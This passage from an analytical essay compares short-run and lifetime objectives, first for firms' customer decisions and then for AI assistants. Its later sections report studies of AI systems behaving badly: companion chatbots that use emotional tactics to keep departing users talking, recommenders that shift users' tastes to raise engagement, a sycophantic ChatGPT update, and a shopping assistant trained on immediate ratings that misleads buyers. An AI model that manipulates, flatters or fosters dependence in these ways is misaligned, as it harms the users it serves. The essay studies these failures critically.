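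The managers' rule uses only the date of the last purchase. If it sorts customers about as well as a lifetime model does, a firm that ranks customers by forecast value may treat them much as it would if it ranked them by recent activity. The comparison is limited because predicting whether a customer will buy again is easier than predicting how much she will spend, and neither method estimates how the firm's actions would change what she does.

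Firms may also calculate lifetime value and then not use it. In *Making customer relationship decisions*, Persson and Ryals (2014) found that the leading Nordic retail banks had systems that could calculate customer lifetime value, but that rules of thumb frequently outweighed it in the banks' decisions.

### When a short-run measure is good enough

Sometimes a firm can safely judge an action by its early results. Medical researchers call such an early result a surrogate. For example, a trial of a heart disease drug may measure cholesterol because waiting for heart attacks would take years. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Prentice (1989) and Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2016).

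Write Z for the early measures, Y for the long-run outcome and a for the action. The surrogate condition is that the action affects Y only through Z. Among similar customers with the same Z, it then makes no difference to Y which action the firm took. Let h(Z) be the average long-run outcome of past customers with early measures Z. If the link between Z and Y is the same now as it was for those customers, then

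E[Y | a] = E[h(Z) | a]

The firm can therefore learn h from old records, run a short experiment to see how the action changes Z, and calculate the long-run effect without waiting for it. If Z is a single number and h is a rising straight line, the action with the highest average Z also has the highest average Y, so a firm that maximises the short-run measure makes the same choices as one that maximises the long-run outcome.

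The Bellman equation relies on the same condition. Its surrogate is the next state, which by definition includes everything about the past that affects the future. A value forecast therefore goes wrong when the recorded state leaves out something that the action changed, such as how irritated the subscriber is.

The condition fails in the running example if the firm uses purchases of the paid extra as its early measure. Suppose its records show that 98 per cent of subscribers who bought the extra unprompted stay, compared with 95 per cent of everyone else. The firm would predict that selling the extra to more people raises retention by 3 percentage points. But those buyers stayed because they were keen, and pushing the extra on other subscribers lowers their retention by 5 percentage points. Pushing the extra therefore reduces a subscriber's value even when it produces a sale, because it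 affects the long-run outcome in a way that the purchase doesn't capture.

A firm can check a surrogate by following some experiments to the end and comparing the results with what the early measures predicted. Google's advert team had this kind of evidence because it had tracked how people's willingness to click changed over months before it used early measures to judge other changes to adverts.

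### The planning-horizon bound

Forecasts also go wrong when there is too little data, and the error matters more the further ahead a firm plans. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) worked out when a decision-maker would do better to plan as if it cared less about the future than it does.

Suppose a firm has seen the result of each action in each state n times. It estimates the transition probabilities from these observations and calculates the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. Let γ* be the discount factor that reflects what the firm really wants, and γ the one it uses for planning, which may be lower. If rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's value, measured with γ*, falls short of the best attainable by at most

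(γ* − γ)Rmax / [(1 − γ*)(1 − γ)] + [2Rmax/(1 − γ)²] × √[ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n]

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best for the given rewards and γ under some set of transition probabilities.

The part before the plus sign is the bias from planning with too low a discount factor. A reward that arrives t periods from now should have the weight γ*ᵗ, but gets only γᵗ. Adding up the differences over all periods gives 1/(1 − γ*) − 1/(1 − γ), which equals the fraction in the formula. The bias is zero when γ equals γ*.

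The rest of the formula is the estimation error. The firm values an action by averaging the values of the n next states it has seen. Each value lies between 0 and Rmax/(1 − γ), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far their average is likely to be from the true average. The limit is Rmax/(1 − γ) times the square root. The same kind of error arises in every period of the plan, so adding up the discounted errors introduces another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The factor of 2 is there because the firm may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the best one.

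Lowering γ shrinks the estimation error quickly because γ enters the formula through a squared term. It can also reduce |Π|, the number of policies that could be best. When γ is 0, the only possible best policy is to take the highest current reward in every state, so the firm doesn't need a forecast. Jiang and colleagues proved that the set of possible best policies never shrinks as γ rises, and eventually includes almost every policy. With more policies to choose from, a bad one is more likely to look best by chance.

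*POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) restates the bound with an extra γ in the estimation error, so that error vanishes when γ is 0. This is reasonable, because the rewards are known and forecasts can't mislead a myopic firm that doesn't use them. The paper also extends the result to a series of related tasks, where data from earlier tasks make it worthwhile to plan further ahead in later ones. A firm launching a new product could similarly use its records of older products.

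The bound is a poor guide to which γ to choose. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues calculated it in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) for problems with ten states, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. The bound is lowest at γ = 0 when there are fewer than 50,000 observations of each action in each state, and lowest at γ = 0.99 when there are more than 900,000. But at γ = 0 it guarantees almost nothing, because the bias alone is 99 times Rmax and no policy can be worth more than 100 times Rmax. Lefebvre and Durand also call the bound loose, because it ignores how much the actions in a particular problem affect what happens next.

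### Experiments on random problems

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on 1,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten states and two actions. An action could lead to any of five states, with random probabilities, and the rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated the probabilities and rewards from between 5 and 50 records of ten random actions each, and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They then scored each policy in the true problem with a discount factor of 0.99.

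The loss was typically U-shaped in γ. Planning with γ at 0 ignored the future, and planning with γ at 0.99 relied too heavily on bad estimates, so a value in between gave the lowest loss. The best γ rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 records it averaged below 0.65. That is an effective horizon of less than three periods, compared with 100 for the true objective. Arumugam and colleagues repeated the experiment and found the same pattern.

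A firm shouldn't copy these numbers. In a random problem, today's action soon stops mattering because the state changes at random, so a short horizon loses little. But a subscriber who leaves is gone for good. Even with only 200 subscribers in each test group, the longer horizon is better for this decision. A firm that plans with γ at 0.99 makes the costly offer about a quarter of the time and loses 84 cents per subscriber on average, while a firm that plans with γ at 0.65 makes it almost every time and loses $3.32.

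Lefebvre and Durand derive a different bound that accounts for this. Both the bias and the estimation error are small when actions barely affect the next state, or when all states have similar values.

A planner can also guard against bad estimates in less drastic ways than lowering γ everywhere. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two and scored the policy on the third. Choosing γ this way did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that sets a separate horizon for each state, depending on how inaccurate its model is near that state. A firm could similarly plan years ahead for types of customer it knows well and only a few months ahead for new ones.

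### Choosing the highest estimate

So far we have assumed that a noisy forecast is as likely to be too high as too low. But a firm that compares several actions picks the one with the highest estimate, and an estimate is more likely to be the highest if it is too high. The chosen action will therefore tend to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased before the firm chose.

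Suppose the firm has ten versions of a one-month message to subscribers. All ten leave retention at 95 per cent, but one brings in an extra $1 of margin. The firm knows the margins exactly but has to estimate retention, so it tries each version on 200 subscribers. Chance alone will typically move the measured retention by about 1.5 points, which is worth $2.56 in later margin.

A manager who maximises this month's margin picks the version with the extra $1 every time. A manager who maximises estimated lifetime value picks it only about 17 per cent of the time, because one of the other nine usually got a lucky test result. On average, the winning version appears to add about $4.08 to a subscriber's value but really adds 17 cents, so the firm does worse under the stock objective than under the flow objective. With 20,000 subscribers per version instead of 200, the second manager would pick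 the right version about 98 per cent of the time.

Arumugam and colleagues call this problem planner overfitting and show how it depends on the number of policies available. If a program chooses from a limited set of policies, its loss is at most what it gives up by leaving out better policies, plus twice the largest error in its estimates for any policy in the set. Adding policies reduces the loss from leaving out good ones, but creates more chances for a large error in the estimates.

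Q-learning makes this kind of selection at every step, because each update uses the highest estimate in the next state. If that estimate is too high by b on average, the error feeds into the estimates for earlier states, and the total can reach γb/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, that is 99 times b. An error that is the same for every action doesn't change their ranking, but actions that are rare in the records have the noisiest estimates, so they are the most likely to be ranked highest by chance. This may be one reason the long-run learners did worse than the short-run ones when Li and colleagues trained them on the charity's actual mailings.

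The usual correction moves each estimate towards the average, and moves the noisiest estimates furthest. Let σ be the typical size of the chance error and τ the typical size of the true differences between actions. Under standard assumptions, the best estimate keeps a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each measured difference. If the true effects of the messages on later value usually differ by about $1, and the chance error is $2.56, this fraction is 13 per cent. A message that seems to add $4 of later value is then estimated to add only 53 cents, which is less than $1 of certain margin.

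As the data get worse, this fraction approaches zero and the manager ranks actions by current margin alone. So a firm that properly allows for its uncertainty moves towards the flow objective when it knows little about the future effects of its actions. A firm that takes noisy forecasts at face value can do worse than if it had ranked actions by current margin alone.

### Updating forecasts as results arrive

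Spotify ran into this problem with new podcasts. Its long-term system used data from users who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier to forecast how many days people would keep listening to it. A newly released show had no such users, and the system gave all new shows the same default forecast. Among new shows, it therefore favoured the ones people were most likely to try, as the older system had.

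Waiting 60 days for each show would have been slow, but researchers at Spotify argued that the firm didn't have to choose between waiting and settling for a short-run measure. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Impatient Bandits*, update the long-run forecast each day as listening records come in. ("Bandit" is the usual name for a problem in which a program learns by repeatedly choosing among options.) From older shows they estimate how listening on each day after discovery relates to listening on every other day. With a single early measure, the forecast for a new show is

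average total + k × (early listening to this show − average early listening)

where k is the covariance between early and total listening across shows, divided by the variance of early listening across shows plus the chance variation in this show's average. Covariance measures how closely two quantities move together. If only a few people have tried the show, chance variation is large, k is close to zero and the forecast stays near the average. The method therefore has the correction for noisy estimates built in.

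The program chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value for each show from the range that is plausible given the data, then recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with few listeners has a wide range, so it is sometimes recommended even when its forecast isn't the highest, which gives the program more data about it.

The data covered 400 shows and 8.77 million listening histories. The median show had 3.4 further days of listening in the 59 days after discovery, and the middle half of shows ranged from 2.6 to 4.6. According to the fitted model, eight days of data account for 50 per cent of the differences between shows in average listening, and a month accounts for 95 per cent. These percentages assume unlimited listeners per show, so they are upper limits. Individual users are harder to predict, and accounting for half the variation in their totals took about ten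 days of data.

McDonald and colleagues then simulated 180 days of recommendations using the real listening histories of 200 shows. One program used a short-run measure, whether users came back the day after discovering a show. It kept up with the new method for about a month, then settled on a few shows that weren't the best and stopped improving. A program that waited for full results did badly for the first 60 days. The new method came closest to matching an imaginary program that could see all 60 days at once.

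Much of this success depended on the older shows. When Zhang and colleagues ran the method in the 2025 paper without the relationships learned from those shows, it did about as badly as waiting the full 60 days. A firm with no comparable history would therefore gain little from early results. The method also assumes that early listening will predict later listening for new shows as it did for old ones, an assumption that surrogates also require.

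Spotify tested the forecasts on hundreds of millions of users for two months. The control group kept the earlier long-term system. The test version ranked shows by their updated forecasts and left out the full method's exploration by random draws, so the result is evidence only about the forecasts. For recently released shows, listening days per recommendation seen, counted over the 60 days after discovery, rose by more than 50 per cent, while the number of recommendations stayed about the same. The test version shifted recommendations from the shows with the least lasting appeal to those with the most.

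New shows also gained nearly 30 per cent more first-time listeners per recommendation. This is surprising, because the control system already ranked new shows by how likely people were to try them. Perhaps it also estimated that likelihood poorly for new shows, and early listening helped to match shows to people's tastes. Across all shows, listening days per recommendation rose by 7 per cent while first-time listens fell slightly, so a team judged on first-time listens would have kept the old forecasts.

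## What would a stock objective change for AI assistants?

### What OpenAI says it measures

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It says that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. The company also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects them to subscribe long term if ChatGPT really helps them.

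Five months later, OpenAI's chief financial officer reported record numbers of daily and weekly users and a free tier supported by advertising and commerce (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). She said adverts should be clearly labelled and useful. She also wrote that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", people use them more deeply and persistently, which makes the company's finances more predictable.

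Minutes, clicks and finished tasks are flows. A return rate is also a flow because it depends on the period measured. A product that 60 per cent of users return to within a day is very different from one that 60 per cent return to within a month. The number of weekly users also covers a period, although it is easy to mistake for a stock of users.

A return rate may still predict a stock, since people who come back often may also keep paying for longer. But the link is weak, because a daily ChatGPT user may cancel next month and someone who needs it only for occasional paperwork may subscribe for years.

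OpenAI argues that people who get real help will come back. To use return rates as evidence of help, the company must assume the converse, that people who come back got real help. But they might also return out of habit, because the product stores their old conversations, or because the last answer left the job half done.

### Lifetime engagement is still engagement

If the reward is minutes of use, the value function is a discounted total of minutes, however long the horizon. Learning something or getting a correct answer changes that total only if it changes how many minutes the user spends later.

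This example returns to the choice between an assistant that answers directly and one that prolongs the conversation with padding, and assumes their answers are equally good. The numbers are invented, and γ is 0.99 a month as before.

| | Direct version | Padded version |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of use per month | 2 | 5 |
| Monthly retention | 97% | 93% |
| Expected lifetime hours | 50 | 63 |
| Monthly margin from a subscriber | $10 | $10 |
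| Expected lifetime margin | $252 | $126 |

A developer who maximises hours picks the padded version, whether the goal is this month's hours or lifetime hours. Padding more than doubles the rate at which users leave, but those who stay use the assistant so much more that lifetime hours still rise. The direct version would produce more lifetime hours only if padding cut retention below about 91 per cent. A developer who maximises lifetime margin picks the direct version, because a subscriber pays the same however long she chats.

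Changing the reward from hours to money therefore reverses the choice here, while lengthening the horizon does not. But the reversal depends on how the developer earns its money. If a free user sees an advert every few minutes, the developer's margin on her rises with her hours, so maximising lifetime margin may also favour padding. A company with both subscribers and free users could have a financial reason to keep subscribers' conversations short and free users' conversations long.

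### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

The case for a stock objective is that it penalises anything that makes users leave, including harms that nobody thought to put in the reward. A developer doesn't need to list every way to annoy people if each one lowers retention.

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants, provide a test. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six such apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to keep the user there, from 13.5 per cent on Chai to 59 per cent on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

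De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect by having 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later study, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

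| Reply to the goodbye | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Demand for an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Pretending to grab the user by the arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |

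Every tactic increased the current flow of messages, but the last three also made people much more inclined to quit. A developer with a stock objective would therefore have good reason to drop those three, while one who counted only messages would keep them.

A farewell that hints at one more thing to say is a harder case for defenders of stock objectives. It kept people in the conversation longest and did not significantly change their intention to quit. Yet people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, and those who stayed did so out of curiosity rather than because they expected to enjoy it. If nobody quits because of the hint, both objectives favour using it.

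These results don't show whether users would leave. The people who rated their intention to quit had read about an imaginary app, had nothing to cancel, and saw the hint only once. Users who see it repeatedly may feel differently. Even a very small effect on retention would change the decision. Suppose a user has 30 conversations a month of 20 messages each, and says goodbye in a fifth of them. The hint then adds about 20 messages to her monthly 600, or 3.4 per cent. With monthly retention at 90 per cent, this gain disappears if the hint lowers retention by more than 0.4 percentage points. A survey with about 200 people per reply is far too small to detect a drop of that size.

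A developer could find out whether the tactic drives users away by running it on a random group of users for many months, as Pandora did with adverts. But even a perfect experiment would measure only how many users leave, and the tactic would still raise lifetime engagement if users felt manipulated but stayed.

### Longer horizons and dependence

A developer with a long horizon also has a reason to spend money on retention, while a manager paid on this month's margin has none. Permanently raising a subscriber's retention from 95 to 97 per cent increases her value from $168.07 to $251.89. The developer gains the same $83.82 whether she stays because the assistant got better, because she can't take her saved conversations elsewhere, or because she has forgotten how to do the work herself.

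Return rates don't distinguish between them either. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Karpas (2026) reports that De Freitas compares this to human relationships, where people go back repeatedly to a good friend but may also go back to someone needy or abusive.

Retention can also rise because the product has changed what people want. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) examined this in simulated users whose tastes shifted with the items they saw. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender that maximised total engagement over the long run pushed users strongly towards one particular taste, while one that maximised immediate engagement pushed them less.

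Carroll and colleagues then used three methods to score the items users had chosen. A third program also maximised long-run engagement, but its objective gave equal weight to how well the items suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Tastes used to score the items | Short-run program | Long-run program | Long-run program with added terms |
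|---|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Users' original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run program did 31 per cent better than the short-run one on the usual measure (top row), but the choices it led users to make were worthless by their original tastes. The added terms largely corrected this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. The paper describes that loss as slight, though a firm paid for engagement would probably disagree.

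The simulation shows only that this can happen. The researchers designed it so that shifting tastes would be rewarded, and they note that not every real setting has this property.

### Whose preferences to add up

In the value function, a given event has the same reward whenever it happens. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI system can change.

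They give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the system shows him one, he scores it at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then scores each further one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, converting him pays once the horizon is three steps or longer. With an endless horizon, and a score of zero for leaving him alone, the total is

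−100 + 100γ + 100γ² + … = −100 + 100γ/(1 − γ)

which is positive for any γ above one half. A very impatient system leaves Bob alone, and a patient one converts him.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who can be in either of two states of mind and can't go back after changing. If the best average reward per period is higher after the change than without it, every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. This is because making the change loses a fixed amount of reward, while the gain from it grows with every period.

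They also give an example that favours long horizons. Clickbait gets an immediate response but gradually destroys trust, so a system chooses it when planning only one step ahead but not when planning further ahead. They conclude that a longer horizon allows forms of influence that take many steps, leaves more time for influence to pay off, and exposes the later costs of influence that looked good at first. The balance between these effects depends on the product, so no horizon is safe for all products.

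Besides changing the horizon, designers could change which preferences the system tries to satisfy, but Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find faults in all of them. Using a person's original preferences can trap her in views she would have outgrown, as when a therapy chatbot keeps encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user once endorsed. Using her final preferences rewards the system for persuading her that it did well. A stricter rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no system, but in Bob's case the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

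### Why people return to something of little value

Engagement and benefit can diverge even if users don't change their minds. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a person who sometimes keeps scrolling through a feed on impulse. The platform in the model is meant to help its users, but it can observe only what they do, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of greater benefit.

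In the model, each item is worth v to the user on average while she is interested, and takes time that she could have spent on something worth W. After each item she remains interested with probability q, so her interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. But each item also has a probability p of drawing her into the next one before she has thought about it. Once her interest has run out, she therefore consumes another p/(1 − p) items on average and loses W on each. Her expected net benefit from a visit is

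(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and the expected number of items is 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p). She can predict this benefit, and visits unless it is negative.

Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9:

| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 11 | 9 |
| 80% | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 |
| 90.9% | 20 | 0 |
| 92% | None, because she stops visiting | 0 |

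As p rises, the user's sessions on the platform keep getting longer until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can adjust only p, engagement is highest at the value that leaves her with no net benefit.

A stock objective doesn't help here. The user is equally willing to come back in every row above the last, so lifetime engagement peaks at the same p as engagement per visit. She quits at the point where she gains nothing from visiting, and a platform that forecasts this correctly will stop just short of it. If she underestimates how often she continues on impulse, she may keep returning at a loss.

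Dependence on the product can also lower the value of the outside option, W. Suppose a user with p at 90.9 per cent comes to rely on the product so much that the alternative is worth only 0.8 to her. Her net benefit per visit rises from 0 to 4, even though the items are the same. The product seems to help her more because she has become worse at doing without it.

In the model, "one more thing" is an attempt to raise p. The model otherwise fits assistants only roughly, since many people ask a single question and leave when they have the answer. It also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much a person enjoys the next item. Impulse is not always bad, either. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, more tempting content is also more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point.

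### Training on simulated conversations

Developers commonly train language models with people's ratings of individual replies. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* acknowledges that relying on such ratings led to a 2025 update that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew the update and said it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. Researchers have tried scoring each reply by what happens afterwards.

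*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores replies by their later effects within a single conversation. For each possible reply, a second language model plays a user whose goal is hidden from the assistant, and the conversation continues for a few turns. The whole conversation then earns points for completing the task, loses up to one point for length, and gains up to one point for how interactive another language model judges it to be. A reply's score is the average over several simulated continuations. This is similar to Q, the value of an action including its later consequences, but it covers only a few turns ahead.

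In one example, a user asks for code to split a text file into words. The ordinary assistant writes a full program straight away but guesses wrongly about what the user wants removed from the text. The trained assistant asks first. A judge that looks only at the immediate reply rates the program higher, but one that looks two or three turns ahead rates the question much higher.

In simulations, a small model trained this way did 18.5 per cent better on tasks than the best untrained alternative and produced 13.3 per cent less text. Its interactivity also rose by 46.3 per cent, but this is weaker evidence because the reward included judged interactivity. In a test with 201 people writing documents, satisfaction rose by 17.6 per cent and time spent fell by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. The time saving is encouraging because an assistant could easily raise satisfaction and interactivity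 by prolonging the conversation.

The training also made the model ask too many questions. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent, but it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent. The writing test provides little evidence about whether people would have finished sooner or come back another day, because everyone had to exchange at least eight messages.

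### Ratings given after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, define the user's utility as the discounted sum of her rewards after she has acted on the assistant's advice, which makes it a stock that belongs to the user. Immediate ratings are a poor substitute because they depend on what she expects to happen, and the assistant can raise her expectations by sounding optimistic.

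Liang and colleagues' main test is a shopping assistant. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant can see which products have it. The researchers trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings given after a language model had simulated the purchase and revealed whether the product met the customer's needs. This second version gained nothing by exaggerating, because its claims couldn't change the product. Language models also provided the ratings used in training.

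Liang and colleagues then tested both versions on 200 people. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
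| Average score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

At the end of the conversation, people rated the two assistants almost equally, although those who used the first did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second.

The task is unusually easy to score because the researchers told each customer what she needed and could check whether she got it. Advice about a career or a marriage is harder to check. Liang and colleagues also treat the user's preferences as fixed, so their method doesn't address systems that change what people want.

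Hindsight improves the measurement of whatever outcome the developer chooses to score, so the same technique could serve a different goal. If the developer simulated whether the customer would renew her subscription and trained the assistant on that, the assistant would learn to secure renewals.

### Measuring value to the user

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes ways to find out what people want on reflection. It concerns recommender systems such as social media feeds, but most of it applies to assistants too. The institute says the best evidence is what users state directly through controls and settings. Only a fraction of people use these, so platforms can also look at which accounts people choose to follow, run surveys, or ask small groups to deliberate in depth, and then predict everyone else's answers. The institute insists that these predictions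 should be based on wishes people have expressed, not on behaviour that only seems to reveal them.

It also suggests that outsiders could check on a platform by surveying its users. If many regret their time on it or report a loss of self-control, the platform is failing them. Such surveys would detect the harm to the person in Kleinberg and colleagues' model who keeps visiting for no benefit, and probably to the shopper who bought the wrong television, but not to Bob, because he is delighted with his conspiracy theories.

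Surveys have to include people who have stopped using the assistant. In the subscriber formula, a customer's value to the firm ends when she cancels, but her own benefits and losses continue. A stock objective that measures those benefits and losses therefore can't multiply each later month's value by her retention rate.

Suppose one assistant does a subscriber's work for her, and another teaches her to do it. While she subscribes, either assistant earns the firm a margin of $10 a month and is worth $15 a month to her, net of the fee. Subscribers who learn leave sooner but can then do the work themselves, which is worth $25 a month to them.

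| | Does the work | Teaches her |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly retention | 97% | 85% |
| Benefit to her after leaving | None | $25 a month |
| Her lifetime value to the firm | $252 | $63 |
| Value of the assistant to her | $378 | $2,437 |

The firm earns four times as much with the assistant that does the work, while the subscriber gets more than six times as much value from the one that teaches. Even if the skill were worth only $5 a month to her after she left, its total value to her would be $563. Maximising lifetime margin would lead the firm to choose the version that is worse for her, however accurate its forecast.

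To calculate the user's stock, a developer would have to count what she gains from the help, judged once she knows how it turned out, and subtract the fee and the value of her time. It would also have to count any skills she gained or lost and any trouble she has in leaving, and keep counting after she cancelled. The fee is income in the firm's stock and a cost in hers, so even an honest developer can't maximise both at once.

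A developer could measure some of these flows. It could ask people a month later whether the advice worked, test whether they can do a task unaided, and pay former users to answer the same questions. It could also record what people want from the assistant when they sign up, and judge later conversations by both their original and their current wishes. If the two scores diverge, as they did in the 2022 simulation, either the users have learned something or the assistant has changed them in ways that serve its objective. Someone has to read the conversations to tell which.
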